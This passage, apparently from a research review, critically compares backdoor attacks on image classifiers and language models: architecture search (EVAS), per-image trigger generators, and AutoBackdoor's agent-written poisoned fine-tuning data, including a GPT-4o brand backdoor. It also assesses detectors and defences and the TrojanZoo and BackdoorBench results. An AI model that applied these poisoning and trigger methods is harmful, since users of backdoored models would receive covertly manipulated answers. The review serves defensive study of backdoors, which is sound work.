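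Both designs lost about 9 points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet16, the EVAS design lost 23 points and ResNet18 lost 15. Pang and colleagues suggest that input-aware triggers activate different neurons for different images, and that the weakness may be spread over the whole network. This could explain why pruning leaves much of the attack in place, but not why the results vary so much between image sets.

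### Is the weakness a backdoor?

The ResNet18 results are the main reason for doubt. The attacker did not choose or alter this architecture, and the network was trained on clean images, yet a generator could still alter most CIFAR-10 images so that the network gave them the attacker's chosen label. This looks like ordinary adversarial vulnerability. The generator just produces the altered images faster than a separate search for each one would.

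The search contributed only the part of the success rate above that baseline. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate was 22 percentage points higher than on ResNet18 before retraining and 33 points higher after. Compared with the more vulnerable random design in each test, it was 28 points higher before retraining and 20 points higher after. On CIFAR-100, it was only 7 points higher than on ResNet18 before retraining and 5 points higher after. The search made the attack more successful in every comparison, but on CIFAR-100 an attacker would have done almost as well against a standard network.

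The maker of a backdoor usually has an advantage over everyone else because only they know the trigger. EVAS also does not give its maker this advantage, because nothing in its design is tied to one attacker's generator. Anyone with the design and similar images can train a network and then train a generator against it, as Pang and colleagues did.

Some researchers use "backdoor" more broadly. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of inserted backdoor have natural counterparts in clean models, much as ordinary software has unintended vulnerabilities. Its examples include input-specific triggers in a clean DenseNet-161, another standard image classifier. By this definition, ResNet18 has a natural backdoor, and EVAS looks for designs with a larger one.

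A clean network can be vulnerable to some patterns without being as easy to exploit as a backdoored one. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) suggests that clean networks may have "backdoors", because patterns recovered for each class can change their predictions. But when the researchers limited the patterns to the size of a small trigger, they were highly effective on a backdoored model and had almost no effect on a clean ResNet-50.

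Two further tests of the EVAS design, neither reported by Pang and colleagues, could help settle the question. A standard adversarial attack on the same four architectures would show whether the design is more fragile in general. Swapping patterns between images, as Nguyen and Tran did, would show whether the network's response depends on the pattern being made for that particular image. On the present evidence, EVAS finds a weakness and makes an existing kind of attack work better, which makes it a borderline case of a backdoor.

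### There is no hidden branch

Childress and colleagues describe EVAS differently in their 2025 survey. They write that the attacker adds a malicious reward term to the search, which then selects an architecture with a dormant "shortcut" sub-graph that responds to a specific trigger pattern. They say the "hard-wired branch" remains after retraining. Their table of attacks also lists searches that draw on malicious building blocks and searches that insert conditional shortcuts into every design, citing work by Pang and colleagues for both.

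The experiments involved none of these. The search scored architectures by condition number alone, rather than adding it to a reward for accuracy, and the search space contained only the five standard operators. The generator computes a new trigger pattern for each image, so there is no specific one. In the original paper, the "shortcuts" are a hypothesis about why certain combinations of convolutions are weak, whereas the survey seems to treat them as components that someone built.

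The retraining results are also evidence against a hard-wired branch in the EVAS design. The designs by Langford and colleagues contain such a branch, and retraining leaves it unchanged because it has no weights. After retraining, the EVAS design's attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 64.6%, as one would expect if much of the weakness depended on the weights.

A defender who inspects the graph of an EVAS architecture would not find a hidden branch, because every operator has an ordinary purpose. If the survey were right, a careful inspection could find one. An attacker could also add a hidden branch by hand to an architecture produced by automated search. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that such architectures are often hard to interpret, which makes them a good place to insert malicious components.

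### Are searched architectures weaker in general?

An architecture search may favour designs that are vulnerable to attack even when nobody intends it to. In *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021) compared designs from ten search methods with seven standard designs made by people. One of the ten methods picked designs at random, which made it a useful control. The researchers trained all the networks the same way and attacked them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet.

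The searched networks were usually more accurate than the standard ones, but also easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made them output the label with the lowest predicted probability in more than 75% of attempts. Trojan Attack, which changes a model's weights and computes a trigger to match, succeeded almost every time on most of the searched networks and lowered their clean accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. It was less effective on the standard networks. When 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images were randomly mislabelled, the searched networks lost 4 percentage points more accuracy than the standard ones.

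The random designs were generally less vulnerable than the other searched networks. This suggests that the vulnerability comes from how the searches select designs, and not only from which designs are available. Many searches save time by evaluating networks before they finish training, which favours designs that learn quickly at the start. In such networks, the error tends to change smoothly as the weights or the input change. This smoothness can help training make steady progress, and it can help an attacker who is adjusting an image in the same way.

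These preferences favour wide, shallow cells with many skip connections. To test whether those features cause the weakness, the researchers altered a design from DARTS, a popular search method. DARTS starts with a weighted mixture of operators on each connection and keeps the operator with the largest weight. Trojan Attack succeeded against the original design 99.9% of the time. Making the cell deeper reduced the success rate to 90.4%, replacing the skip connections with convolutions reduced it to 98.8%, and making both changes reduced it to 84.2%.

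The shape of the cell matters, but changing it is only a partial remedy. With both changes, the attack reduced clean accuracy by 4.6 points instead of 2.7, and the network became more sensitive to mislabelled training data. The experiment tested only one searched design. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly, made some searched networks about as robust as the standard ones, but others remained less robust and less accurate.

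The later EVAS work gives only limited support to the idea that networks that learn quickly are easier to attack. In 2021, Pang and colleagues had mentioned the condition number of the neural tangent kernel as another possible sign of vulnerability. When they measured it in the EVAS work for target networks without a generator, it had almost no relation to the success of input-aware triggers. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.10. It should have been clearly negative if fast-learning networks were easier to attack. The difference in attack and search space may explain this result, but it means that learning speed is not a reliable warning sign for every attack.

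The 2021 results also point to a missing comparison in the EVAS paper. Its baselines, ResNet18 and two random designs, are reasonable, but they don't include a design chosen by an ordinary search of the same space. If ordinary searches also tend to select vulnerable designs, part of the EVAS design's lead over the baselines might appear without any attacker. A user deciding whether to trust a published architecture would want to know how much worse a malicious search is than an ordinary one.

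### Attacks on the search, and searches for resistance

An attacker who does not run the search could try to influence it by poisoning the data it uses. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) tested this with altered images that kept their correct labels and found that DARTS was robust to the attack. One reason the attack is difficult is that the search favours architectures that perform well on clean data, which conflicts with the attacker's goal. The result suggests that influencing someone else's search is much harder than running one's own and publishing the resulting architecture. It does not weaken EVAS, whose attacker controls the search from the start.

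Defenders can also use automated search to make backdoors harder to learn. *Mithridates* (2023) measures how readily a model learns a simple artificial backdoor, then searches for training settings that make it harder to learn. The paper also gives a small example of how an architecture search could include the same goal. However, it addresses backdoors introduced through poisoned data, so a network that resists them might still be easy to attack with a generator trained afterwards.

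A user could check for EVAS more directly by repeating the attack. They would train the published design and a standard architecture on the same images, train a generator against each, and compare the success rates. This takes far less work than searching thousands of designs and doesn't require knowing the attacker's generator.

There appears to be no independent replication of EVAS and no published defence designed specifically for it. The evidence for a malicious search comes from one research group, one small search space and, in the main experiments, one architecture tested on images no larger than 32×32 pixels. Running the search several times and attacking every design it returned would show whether it reliably finds weak architectures.

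## What changes when triggers and poisoned data are generated automatically?

The trigger generator that Pang and colleagues trained against the architectures they found by search came from an earlier attack on image classifiers. In that attack, a network produced the triggers, but people designed everything else. Language-model agents have since automated more of the process, including writing the poisoned data.

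### A separate trigger for every image

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) trained a trigger generator jointly with the target model. The generator turned random noise into patterns, so the attacker had many triggers, but none was specific to one image. Nguyen and Tran instead computed each trigger from the image it would be added to and made it useless on other images.

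During training, most images stay clean and keep their correct labels. Some get their own trigger and the target label. Others get a trigger made for a different image but keep their correct labels, which teaches the classifier to respond only when the trigger matches the image. Training also penalises the trigger generator for giving similar patterns to different images.

The detection methods Neural Cleanse and STRIP both rely on a trigger that works on many images. When each image gets its own generated trigger, no single pattern works on every image. STRIP blends each image with others, and a blended image no longer matches its trigger, so the model's predictions vary as they would for a clean image. In Nguyen and Tran's tests, all the models stayed below Neural Cleanse's threshold for flagging a backdoor, and STRIP measured similar entropy for triggered and clean images.

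The researchers also removed parts of the training process to see which ones mattered. Without the mismatched triggers, the generator's patterns worked on almost any image, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the backdoored model, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Without the penalty for similar patterns, the generator produced the same trigger for every image, and the classifier failed to learn because identical inputs had to receive both the correct label and the target label. Generating triggers automatically is therefore not enough to evade Neural Cleanse, and the full attack evaded it because each trigger failed on other images.

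These triggers are easy for a person to see, and Nguyen and Tran themselves call them unnatural. The attacker must also run the generator on the image the classifier will receive, which is easy with an uploaded file but much harder with a stop sign that a passing car will photograph.

One of their results probably makes the attack look more robust than it is. Lightly smoothing the CIFAR-10 images cut clean accuracy from 94.7% to 69.3%, while 99.6% of triggered images still got the target label. But when each class had its own target label, the same smoothing cut the success rate from 93.2% to 66.6%, about as much as it cut clean accuracy. With a single target, a blurred image counts as a success whenever the network gives it that label, even if the trigger no longer works.

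### How detectors responded

Two years later, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, measured how well existing detectors worked against these triggers and proposed a new detector, Beatrix. The table gives their results for traffic signs. The F1 score combines the share of backdoors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

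| Detector | What it judges | F1, universal triggers | F1, input-aware triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Each class | 75.4% | 12.4% |
| Activation clustering | Each class | 92.5% | 11.1% |
| MNTD, a meta-classifier | The whole model | 85.8% | 69.4% |
| STRIP | Each input | 91.9% | 29.7% |
| Beatrix | Each class | 96.8% | 91.1% |
| Beatrix | Each input | 98.1% | 99.8% |

Neural Cleanse found only 8 of the 43 infected classes and raised 78 false alarms. The paper's abstract gives 36.9% as the best result for earlier detectors, but MNTD did much better. MNTD evaluates whole models, which may be why the abstract leaves it out.

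Beatrix checks which features inside the network are active together. In an invented example, two features are either both on or both off in real aeroplane images, while exactly one of them is on in triggered images. Each feature is on half the time in both groups, so a detector that compares averages finds no difference. But the product of the two features is 1 in half of the real images and 0 in all of the triggered ones. Beatrix calculates many such products, learns their normal range for each class from clean images, and flags inputs whose products fall outside it.

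The researchers gave Beatrix 30 clean images per class, though as few as 8 were enough to identify the infected class. Beatrix also needs access to the network's internal activity and to some triggered inputs, so it can't show that a model is clean before anyone has tried to attack it. Input-aware triggers have since become a routine test for detectors. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) includes them among the eight established attacks it uses to evaluate a new detector.

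### An agent that writes the poisoned data

In AutoBackdoor, by Li and colleagues, the attacker supplies a topic and the target that should appear in the answers. A language-model agent proposes a trigger phrase that suits the topic, then writes questions containing the phrase and answers containing the target. It checks whether each example reads naturally, rewrites or discards those that don't, and starts the fine-tuning.

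A run with 100 poisoned examples took about 21 minutes and cost about $0.32 in computing. Li and colleagues give no comparable figures for a person doing the same work, so it is unclear how much work the agent saved. They uploaded the poisoned data for OpenAI's models to the company's fine-tuning service by hand. The backdoor in GPT-4o worked 99.9% of the time with 200 poisoned examples.

Most of the experiments used smaller open models and three kinds of attack. The first made a model recommend McDonald's when a question mentioned fast food. The second made it claim that McDonald's was an AI company, and the third made it recommend accepting a scientific paper that contained a particular sentence.

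The table compares AutoBackdoor with four attacks that used hand-chosen triggers. The results are for the recommendation test on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 200 poisoned examples per attack. A higher stealth score means the trigger is harder to notice in the question.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Stealth score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, random position | A made-up word | 94.7% | 2.03 |
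| BadNets, fixed position | The same word | 98.7% | 2.00 |
| Virtual prompt injection (VPI) | A phrase about an unrelated company | 96.9% | 3.16 |
| Multi-trigger attack | Several words that do not fit the question | 96.7% | 3.35 |
| AutoBackdoor | "Fast food" | 96.3% | 5.00 |

The success rates are practically the same. They span 4 percentage points, or about two answers on the 50-question test set. Another table in the paper lists 91.4% for AutoBackdoor with the same agent design and model and 200 poisoned examples, but doesn't name the task. AutoBackdoor's own results may therefore vary more than the attacks differ from each other.

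AutoBackdoor did not consistently need less data either. With 10 poisoned examples, it had the highest success rate in the LLaMA recommendation test (60.7%, against 52.1% to 60.3% for the others) and the lowest in the false-claim test (25.5%, against 35.3% to 40.9%). With 200 examples, it also had the lowest success rate in the false-claim test on Qwen-2.5-7B (63.1%, against 68.8% to 90.2%).

The success rates for recommendations need a baseline because some correct answers also name the target brand. A clean LLaMA model mentioned McDonald's in 33% of its answers to the fast-food questions. For four other pairs of topic and brand, such as electric cars and Tesla, it named the brand in 26% to 36% of its answers. The backdoors raised these rates to between 92% and 97%. A defence that removed a backdoor completely would still leave a measured success rate of about a third.

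### What the stealth score measures

GPT-4 scored stealth from the question alone, rating how well any trigger blended in based on odd words, fluency, relevance and position. Its instructions gave the made-up word from the BadNets attacks as an example of an odd word, which almost guaranteed BadNets a low score.

The agent's own filter applies much the same criterion, rejecting examples in which the trigger reads awkwardly, so the remaining examples are likely to be judged natural. The paper describes no such filter for the hand-chosen attacks. AutoBackdoor scored exactly 5.00 in all 24 combinations of model, task and amount of poisoning in the first two tests, which suggests that the scale was too easy for it. The three models do not provide separate evidence, because GPT-4 was not given their answers and each attack's scores are identical across models.

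A judge also has little to notice, because the trigger "fast food" is simply the topic, and a question about fast food normally contains those words. A person could have chosen the same phrase in a few seconds and would presumably have got the same score. The comparison changes both who chose the trigger and what kind of trigger it is, so it can't show that the agent made the difference.

A fairer comparison would have used natural phrases chosen by people, which were already in use before agents could write them. *Natural Backdoor Attack on Text Data* (2020) reports success rates of 92% for natural triggers that change characters and 100% for those that add words or sentences. VPI also originally used topics as triggers. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) say that a question about a particular politician, for example, can activate it.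 Li and colleagues' version instead put a fixed phrase about OpenAI in front of questions about fast food, which made the trigger easier to spot.

Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each poisoned question contained a trigger. It detected nearly all of the BadNets questions, 40% to 70% of those from VPI and the multi-trigger attack, and only 5% to 8% of AutoBackdoor's. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) cites AutoBackdoor as an attack whose phrases evade detectors of this kind. Li and colleagues do not report how often GPT-4 flagged ordinary questions. If it flagged 5% of those too, it was hardly detecting AutoBackdoor, which would be unsurprising because AutoBackdoor's questions look so ordinary.

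### Are these backdoors harder to remove?

Li and colleagues conclude that backdoors made by an agent are harder to remove than handcrafted ones. They tested four defences on LLaMA-3.1-8B:

- Fine-tuning continued training on 200 clean examples.
- Pruning removed half of the weights, choosing those that appeared least important.
- CleanGen compared the suspect model's word choices with those of a second model and replaced words that the suspect model favoured far more strongly.
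- CROW retrained the model so that its internal state changed more smoothly from layer to layer, on the assumption that a trigger causes abrupt changes.

The table gives the attack success rates that remained.

| Test and defence | Hand-chosen triggers | AutoBackdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, fine-tuning | 70.5% to 78.7% | 73.5% |
| Recommendation, pruning | 65.7% to 74.8% | 71.4% |
| Recommendation, CleanGen | 67.4% to 73.5% | 75.5% |
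| Recommendation, CROW | 72.3% to 85.6% | 89.8% |
| False claim, fine-tuning | 74.1% to 79.0% | 68.8% |
| False claim, pruning | 73.1% to 89.2% | 78.5% |
| False claim, CleanGen | 70.6% to 96.1% | 90.2% |
| False claim, CROW | 64.3% to 84.3% | 93.1% |

AutoBackdoor was the hardest to remove in three of the eight comparisons and the easiest in one. Its lead under CleanGen in the recommendation test was only 2 points, or one answer in 50. The results support the general claim only for CROW, where AutoBackdoor led by 4 and 9 points. This makes sense given how CROW works, since a word that fits the question should disrupt the model's internal processing less than one that doesn't. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation but did not test it.

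All of the defences left success rates above 64% for every attack, which may be the more important finding. But the outcome depends on the task. For the model that reviewed papers, three passes of fine-tuning on new clean data reduced the success rate from 56% to 0%. This backdoor was weak to begin with, reaching 56% only when half of the training examples were poisoned and the model had already learned to write ordinary reviews.

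### Triggers that innocent users set off

Users might type a trigger by chance if it is a common phrase, and a backdoor that activates too often could be discovered. In *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring this risk with the false triggered rate. They add part of a trigger to ordinary inputs, record how often the model gives the attacker's label, and average the results over several plausible fragments.

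One test used a model that classified film reviews, with a trigger sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence made the model give the attacker's chosen label to 96.0% of reviews, but the part about friends alone did so for 94.4%, the part about last weekend for 92.7%, and the part about the cinema for 39.6%. A clean model gave that label to reviews with the same fragments only 6% to 7% of the time. People often write such things in reviews, so users would soon trigger the backdoor by accident.

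A rare trigger word is unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident, but it is easier to notice in the input. If a defender deletes a word that does not belong, the rest of the text becomes much more predictable to a language model. When Yang and colleagues deleted each word in turn, the rare trigger word was always among the 10% whose removal made the text most predictable. They reduced both problems by training a model to respond only when several trigger words appeared together, a combination that a user is unlikely to write by chance.

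Everyday objects other than the trigger can also activate a backdoor in an image classifier. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested face-recognition models with a bandana as the trigger. More than half of 26 other accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time. Models with a sunglasses trigger made few such mistakes at first, because three people in the clean training data wore glasses. After the researchers removed those people and trained new models, all 15 pairs of sunglasses they tested activated the backdoor every time.

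AutoBackdoor's fast-food trigger is an extreme case, because every question that contains the phrase activates the backdoor. If a tester asked ten such questions and the answers were independent, the backdoored model would name McDonald's in all ten about 72% of the time at the reported rates. A clean model would do so about once in 57,000 attempts. The trigger is well hidden in each question, but anyone who thinks to test that topic can easily find the bias. Li and colleagues did not measure how often related questions, such as ones about burgers, also activate the backdoor.

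Whether this is a weakness depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to advertise a brand benefits each time an unsuspecting customer gets the recommendation. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) used grammatical errors as triggers so that ordinary users of a search system would spread the attacker's content. However, the paper warns that a trigger that is too common would expose the backdoor.

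An attacker who wants to control when the backdoor activates has to avoid common phrases as triggers. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) therefore requires triggers to be rare in ordinary conversation, and checks candidate words against three large collections of chats. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026), a language model picks trigger words from the background details of a prompt, which can be changed without altering the user's request. This separates the trigger from the topic, unlike the fast-food example, and shows that automated selection can avoid common phrases.

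### Tests and defences from 2026

No one appears to have independently replicated AutoBackdoor. The closest test is by Das and colleagues, who ran more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that make Llama-2 models biased about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some backdoors were triggered by particular words, such as "truck" or "honestly", and others by the topic itself. GPT-5-nano rated how negative the answers were from 0 to 1, and the model without a backdoor scored 0.13.

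VPI, which uses the topic as the trigger, made the answers most negative. Its two versions averaged 0.37 and 0.48, while the attacks triggered by particular words averaged between 0.17 and 0.22. But another attack triggered by the topic, which used plain fine-tuning, averaged only 0.21. Das and colleagues suspect that VPI did better because GPT-4 wrote its poisoned answers, while the weaker Llama-2 wrote those for the other attacks. If they are right, using a capable model to write the data may matter more than using one to choose the trigger. None of the attacks made the answers much more positive than they already were.

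CleanGen and CROW both weakened these backdoors, a more encouraging result than AutoBackdoor's, but each either substantially reduced the model's general ability or required a lot of extra computing. The two studies used different models, and one measured the tone of an answer while the other measured whether it mentioned a brand, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that existing defences can weaken backdoors with topic triggers.

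Defenders can also generate triggers automatically. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to propose triggers for a suspect model, rewarding it according to how the suspect model responds. Because the language model proposes whole phrases, the method doesn't need to adjust text in small steps. They then train the suspect model to resist these triggers, which reduced attack success rates by 76.2% on average.

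A natural trigger doesn't protect a backdoor from a detector that looks only at the model's output. BAIT is one such detector, but it needs the backdoor to have a fixed target text. *SpecGuard* (2026) instead uses a smaller model that many systems already run to speed up text generation. The small model drafts the next few words, and the large model accepts or rejects them. When a backdoor activates, a clean draft model usually can't predict the attacker's answer, so the large model rejects more of its words.

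SpecGuard's signal shrinks if the draft model would have produced the same text as the backdoored model. This could make biased recommendations harder to detect, because a clean model already names McDonald's in a third of its answers about fast food. A false claim that McDonald's is an AI company should be easier to catch, since a clean draft model is unlikely to write it.

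## Which kind gives an attacker more stealth and more control?

Hong and colleagues present handcrafted backdoors as harder to detect than the usual kind, while Li and colleagues present them as easier to detect. They disagree less than it appears, because both compare their attacks with BadNets-style data poisoning, a conspicuous attack in which a person chooses the trigger and training sets the weights. Hong and colleagues treat BadNets as automated because they edit weights by hand, whereas Li and colleagues treat it as handcrafted because their agent proposes the trigger.

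Hong and colleagues looked for traces of the backdoor in the finished model, whereas Li and colleagues mainly had GPT-4 judge the text of the questions. A backdoor can pass one kind of check and fail the other. A checkerboard in the corner of a photograph is obvious to anyone who looks at it, even if the edited weights are hard to detect. "Fast food" is inconspicuous in a question, but fine-tuning the model to respond to it may have left a clear trace in the weights, which Li and colleagues did not check.

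Each group claims that its own method gives an attacker more stealth and more control. Hong and colleagues argue that poisoning limits an attacker to whatever training produces, whereas someone editing weights can adapt the edits to a known defence. They report evading existing defences in fewer than ten attempts on an ordinary processor. Li and colleagues argue that hand-chosen triggers are rigid and take a lot of work, whereas an agent can fit a trigger to any topic.

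Neither conclusion is secure, even considered separately. Trigger size explains much of Hong and colleagues' success against Neural Cleanse, and Li and colleagues changed both the type of trigger and who chose it.

### The kinds side by side

The table compares five kinds of backdoor. "Measured" means an experiment tested the point, often on only one or two models. "Argued" means the point follows from how the method works or from the researchers' reasoning.

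| | Edited weights | Designed architecture | Searched architecture | Trained trigger generator | Agent-written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace in the training data | None (argued) | None (argued) | None (argued) | Altered examples, which the attacker can withhold (argued) | GPT-4 flagged 5% to 8% of questions (measured) |
| Trace in the weights | No outliers in the network checked (measured) | None; identical to clean weights (measured) | None inserted (argued) | Neural Cleanse missed most infected classes (measured) | Unknown |
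| Trace in the architecture | None (argued) | Extra operations, which reviewers often missed (measured) | Only standard parts (argued) | None (argued) | None (argued) |
| Trace in the inputs | A visible pattern in the tests; how noticeable is unknown | A small checkerboard in the tests; how noticeable is unknown | STRIP did no better than chance (measured) | Often obvious to the eye (measured) | GPT-4 rated the wording natural (measured) |
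| Choice of trigger | Fixed patterns, which a program adjusts in deeper networks (measured) | Any exact pattern (argued) | Little, since a generator computes it (argued) | Little, since a generator computes it (argued) | The attacker sets the topic and the agent finds the phrase (argued) |
| Choice of target | Any label (argued) | Any label (measured) | Any label (argued), with partial success (measured) | One label for all images, or one per class (measured) | Many kinds of answer, with varying success (measured) |
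| Access needed | The trained weights and a few dozen images (measured) | The design that the user adopts (argued) | The design; the highest success rates also required the user's weights (measured) | The training process (argued) | The fine-tuning data (argued) |
| Expertise needed | Knowledge of how the network works inside (argued) | Network design (argued) | Architecture search and training (argued) | Training two networks together (argued) | Little, since the agent does most of the work (argued) |
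| Computation needed | Minutes to about an hour (measured) | Little (argued) | A search and a trained generator; total unknown | Joint training; extra cost unknown | About 21 minutes for 100 examples (measured) |
| Survives retraining from scratch on clean data | No (measured) | Yes (measured) | Partly (measured) | No (argued) | No (argued) |

The entries on expertise are the least certain, because none of these studies measured how much skill an attacker needs. The entries on access may matter most in practice, since few attackers could use all five methods.

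### Does a precise backdoor leave more to find?

The table suggests a trade-off between control and stealth. An attacker who designs a backdoor by hand can specify the exact trigger and target, but has to add components that a reviewer might find. An automated search can use only standard components, but the attacker has to accept whatever weakness it finds.

*TrojanZoo* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a platform for running different attacks and defences on the same images and networks. By its 2022 revision, the platform had eight attacks and 14 defences. One of the attacks, the "embarrassingly simple backdoor" (ESB), adds a module that recognises the trigger and overwrites the network's prediction. With an opaque trigger on a ten-class version of ImageNet, ESB succeeded 100% of the time. Neural Cleanse gave ESB models an anomaly index of 0.04, far below its detection threshold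 of 2.

However, ESB needs the trigger to match almost exactly. When the trigger was 80% transparent, ESB's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 10.3%, about what guessing would give. A defence that adds random noise to the image and averages the predictions cut ESB's success rate by 89 percentage points, but the other seven attacks' rates by at most 0.5 points. Pang and colleagues point out that comparing the network with its specification could also expose this type of attack.

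A handcrafted component is not necessarily durable. Fine-pruning removed the ESB backdoor completely, but it should have less effect on the designs by Langford and colleagues, which detect their triggers using operations that have no weights.

EVAS, Pang and colleagues' search for weak architectures, gave the attacker more stealth and less control. It needed no unusual components, but the attack often failed and the attacker could not specify the trigger.

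### Cases that break the pattern

Editing a network's weights gives an attacker precision without changing the architecture. Hong and colleagues always targeted the label "0" in their experiments, but they explain that the same neurons could serve any other label. The small loss of accuracy on clean data is an unreliable warning sign, because further training on clean data sometimes restored it. Editing gave them less control in deeper networks, where a program had to adjust the trigger to suit the network.

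AutoBackdoor is an exception to the pattern because it automates the choice of trigger but still lets the attacker choose the target. Besides their three main tests, Li and colleagues tried targets involving medical misinformation, financial fraud and political bias. With 200 poisoned examples, success rates were between 97.9% and 98.7%. They give no rates for a clean model on these tasks, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from the backdoor. The method also did much worse at manipulating paper reviews, so it does not work equally well for every target an attacker might choose.

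Automation can also make a trigger more conspicuous. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared triggered images with clean ones on several measures of image quality. Most attacks changed the images little, but Nguyen and Tran's input-aware triggers were often highly visible. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the generator's training, which doesn't limit how visible its patterns are. Another attack, which computed a trigger restricted to low frequencies (gradual changes across the image), also did badly on one of the measures.

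Choosing a trigger by hand does not always give precise control either. Wu and colleagues trained networks with a BadNets patch in one position and tested them with the patch elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with the patch in the top left corner also responded to it in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. The effect did not appear on CIFAR-100. Training, rather than the attacker, determined what else would activate the backdoor. A designer who writes an exact condition into the architecture avoids this problem, but then has the same difficulty as ESB with triggers that differ slightly from the intended one.

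### Trade-offs in a fixed setting

Separate papers use different networks, images and triggers, so the success rates they report are hard to compare. TrojanZoo removes many of these differences. For each attack and setting, Pang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models and tested each with 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. In their main comparison of triggers, they adjusted the training so that no attack lowered clean accuracy by more than 3%.

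The table shows five of the eight attacks. Latent Backdoor trains the model to represent triggered images similarly to images of the target class, which is meant to help the backdoor survive fine-tuning. IMC adjusts the trigger and the model together. All the triggers cover 3×3 pixels. They are 80% transparent in the first two columns of success rates and opaque in the remaining tests.

| Attack | How the attacker gets the trigger | Success with a faint trigger | After fine-tuning the whole network | After moving from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | Triggered images caught by STRIP | Neural Cleanse index |
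|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Chosen in advance | 72.4% | 30.4% | 77.0% | 7% | 3.08 |
| Trojan Attack | Chosen shape, computed pattern | 91.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 13% | 2.69 |
| Latent Backdoor | Chosen in advance | 100% | 95.3% | 10.0% | 91% | 2.12 |
| IMC | Computed together with the model | 100% | 88.7% | 14.3% | 99% | 1.66 |
| ESB | Chosen in advance | 10.3% | Not reported | Not reported | 10% | 0.04 |

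Whether BadNets or IMC is stealthier depends on the detector. STRIP caught 7% of the BadNets images, close to its 5% false-alarm rate, but 99% of the IMC images. Neural Cleanse flagged the BadNets models but on average passed the IMC models. Both attacks use universal triggers, so the difference between universal and input-aware triggers can't explain the reversal.

The difference may come from how each detector works. IMC optimises its trigger to have a strong effect, so the trigger still dominates after STRIP blends the image with others, which exposes the attack. The BadNets trigger is weaker and loses its effect more easily. Pang and colleagues suggest that IMC does well against Neural Cleanse because adjusting the trigger and the model together distorts the model less.

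Transfer to new images shows another trade-off. On the ImageNet classes, the four attacks tested for transfer succeeded between 90% and 98% of the time. After the move to CIFAR-10, only BadNets still worked reliably, and the other three fell to between 10% and 27%. Latent Backdoor, which had survived fine-tuning on the original images better than any other attack, fell to the level of guessing. Pang and colleagues think the more heavily optimised attacks fit their training data too closely. They conclude that weaker attacks transfer better, but this rests largely on the BadNets result.

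Optimisation helped most when the trigger was faint and the images were large. With a 7×7 trigger at 80% transparency on ImageNet, IMC succeeded 96.6% of the time, while BadNets and Trojan Attack stayed below 12%. An attacker who wants people to overlook the trigger therefore has good reason to automate its design.

On small images, changing the shape of the hand-chosen trigger worked almost as well as computing its pattern. Pang and colleagues replaced the 3×3 square with nine pixels in random positions, which raised the success rate of BadNets from 72.4% to 97.6% and that of Trojan Attack from 91.5% to 98.5%. Trojan Attack's lead shrank from 19 points to 1, so much of the apparent advantage of computing the pattern came from the square shape that both attacks had used.

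### More poisoning can make removal easier

BackdoorBench covers more attacks and defences than TrojanZoo. The 2024 edition has 20 attacks and 32 defences, up from eight and nine in the original. Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings, using four image sets, four networks and poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

Without a defence, poisoning more of the data usually raised the attack's success rate. But when the defender fine-tuned the model on clean images, the success rate often rose with the amount of poisoning and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues examined this with an attack that poisons images without changing their labels. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network correctly classified 99% of the defender's clean images, so fine-tuning had little to correct. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning then changed the network much more and weakened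 the backdoor.

The same attack showed an even sharper contrast against a defence that looks for poisoned examples early in training and then makes the network unlearn them. Of the 500 images the defence set aside as suspicious, none was poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all were when it was 10%. An attacker who poisoned more data to strengthen the backdoor would have made it much easier to remove.

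This does not hold for every defence. With spectral signatures and activation clustering, which try to filter out poisoned examples, the attack's success rate mostly kept rising with the amount of poisoning. Wu and colleagues think this happened because more poisoned examples slipped past the filters. The attacker therefore can't choose the best amount without knowing which defence the user will run.

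BackdoorBench also shows that most defences removed BadNets easily but struggled with Blended, an older attack that lays a faint pattern over the whole image. In both attacks, a person chooses the trigger and training installs it, so the difference must come from the trigger itself. A study that compares an automated attack only with BadNets therefore uses a weak example of a handcrafted trigger.

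### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of handcrafting. A fair test would compare a handcrafted backdoor with an automatically generated one that alters the same part of the same model, uses the same type of trigger and succeeds equally often. The success rates have to match because a backdoor that seldom works can be hard to detect for that reason alone.

The current benchmarks can't fill this gap. All 20 attacks in BackdoorBench work through poisoned data or control of the training process, and none edits weights by hand or adds components to the architecture. Childress and colleagues also criticise its limited coverage of architectural backdoors. These gaps may be partly because Wu and colleagues left out attacks with many steps that are hard to reproduce, which could exclude the layer-by-layer editing used by Hong and colleagues. TrojanZoo includes ESB but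 no searched architecture to compare it with.

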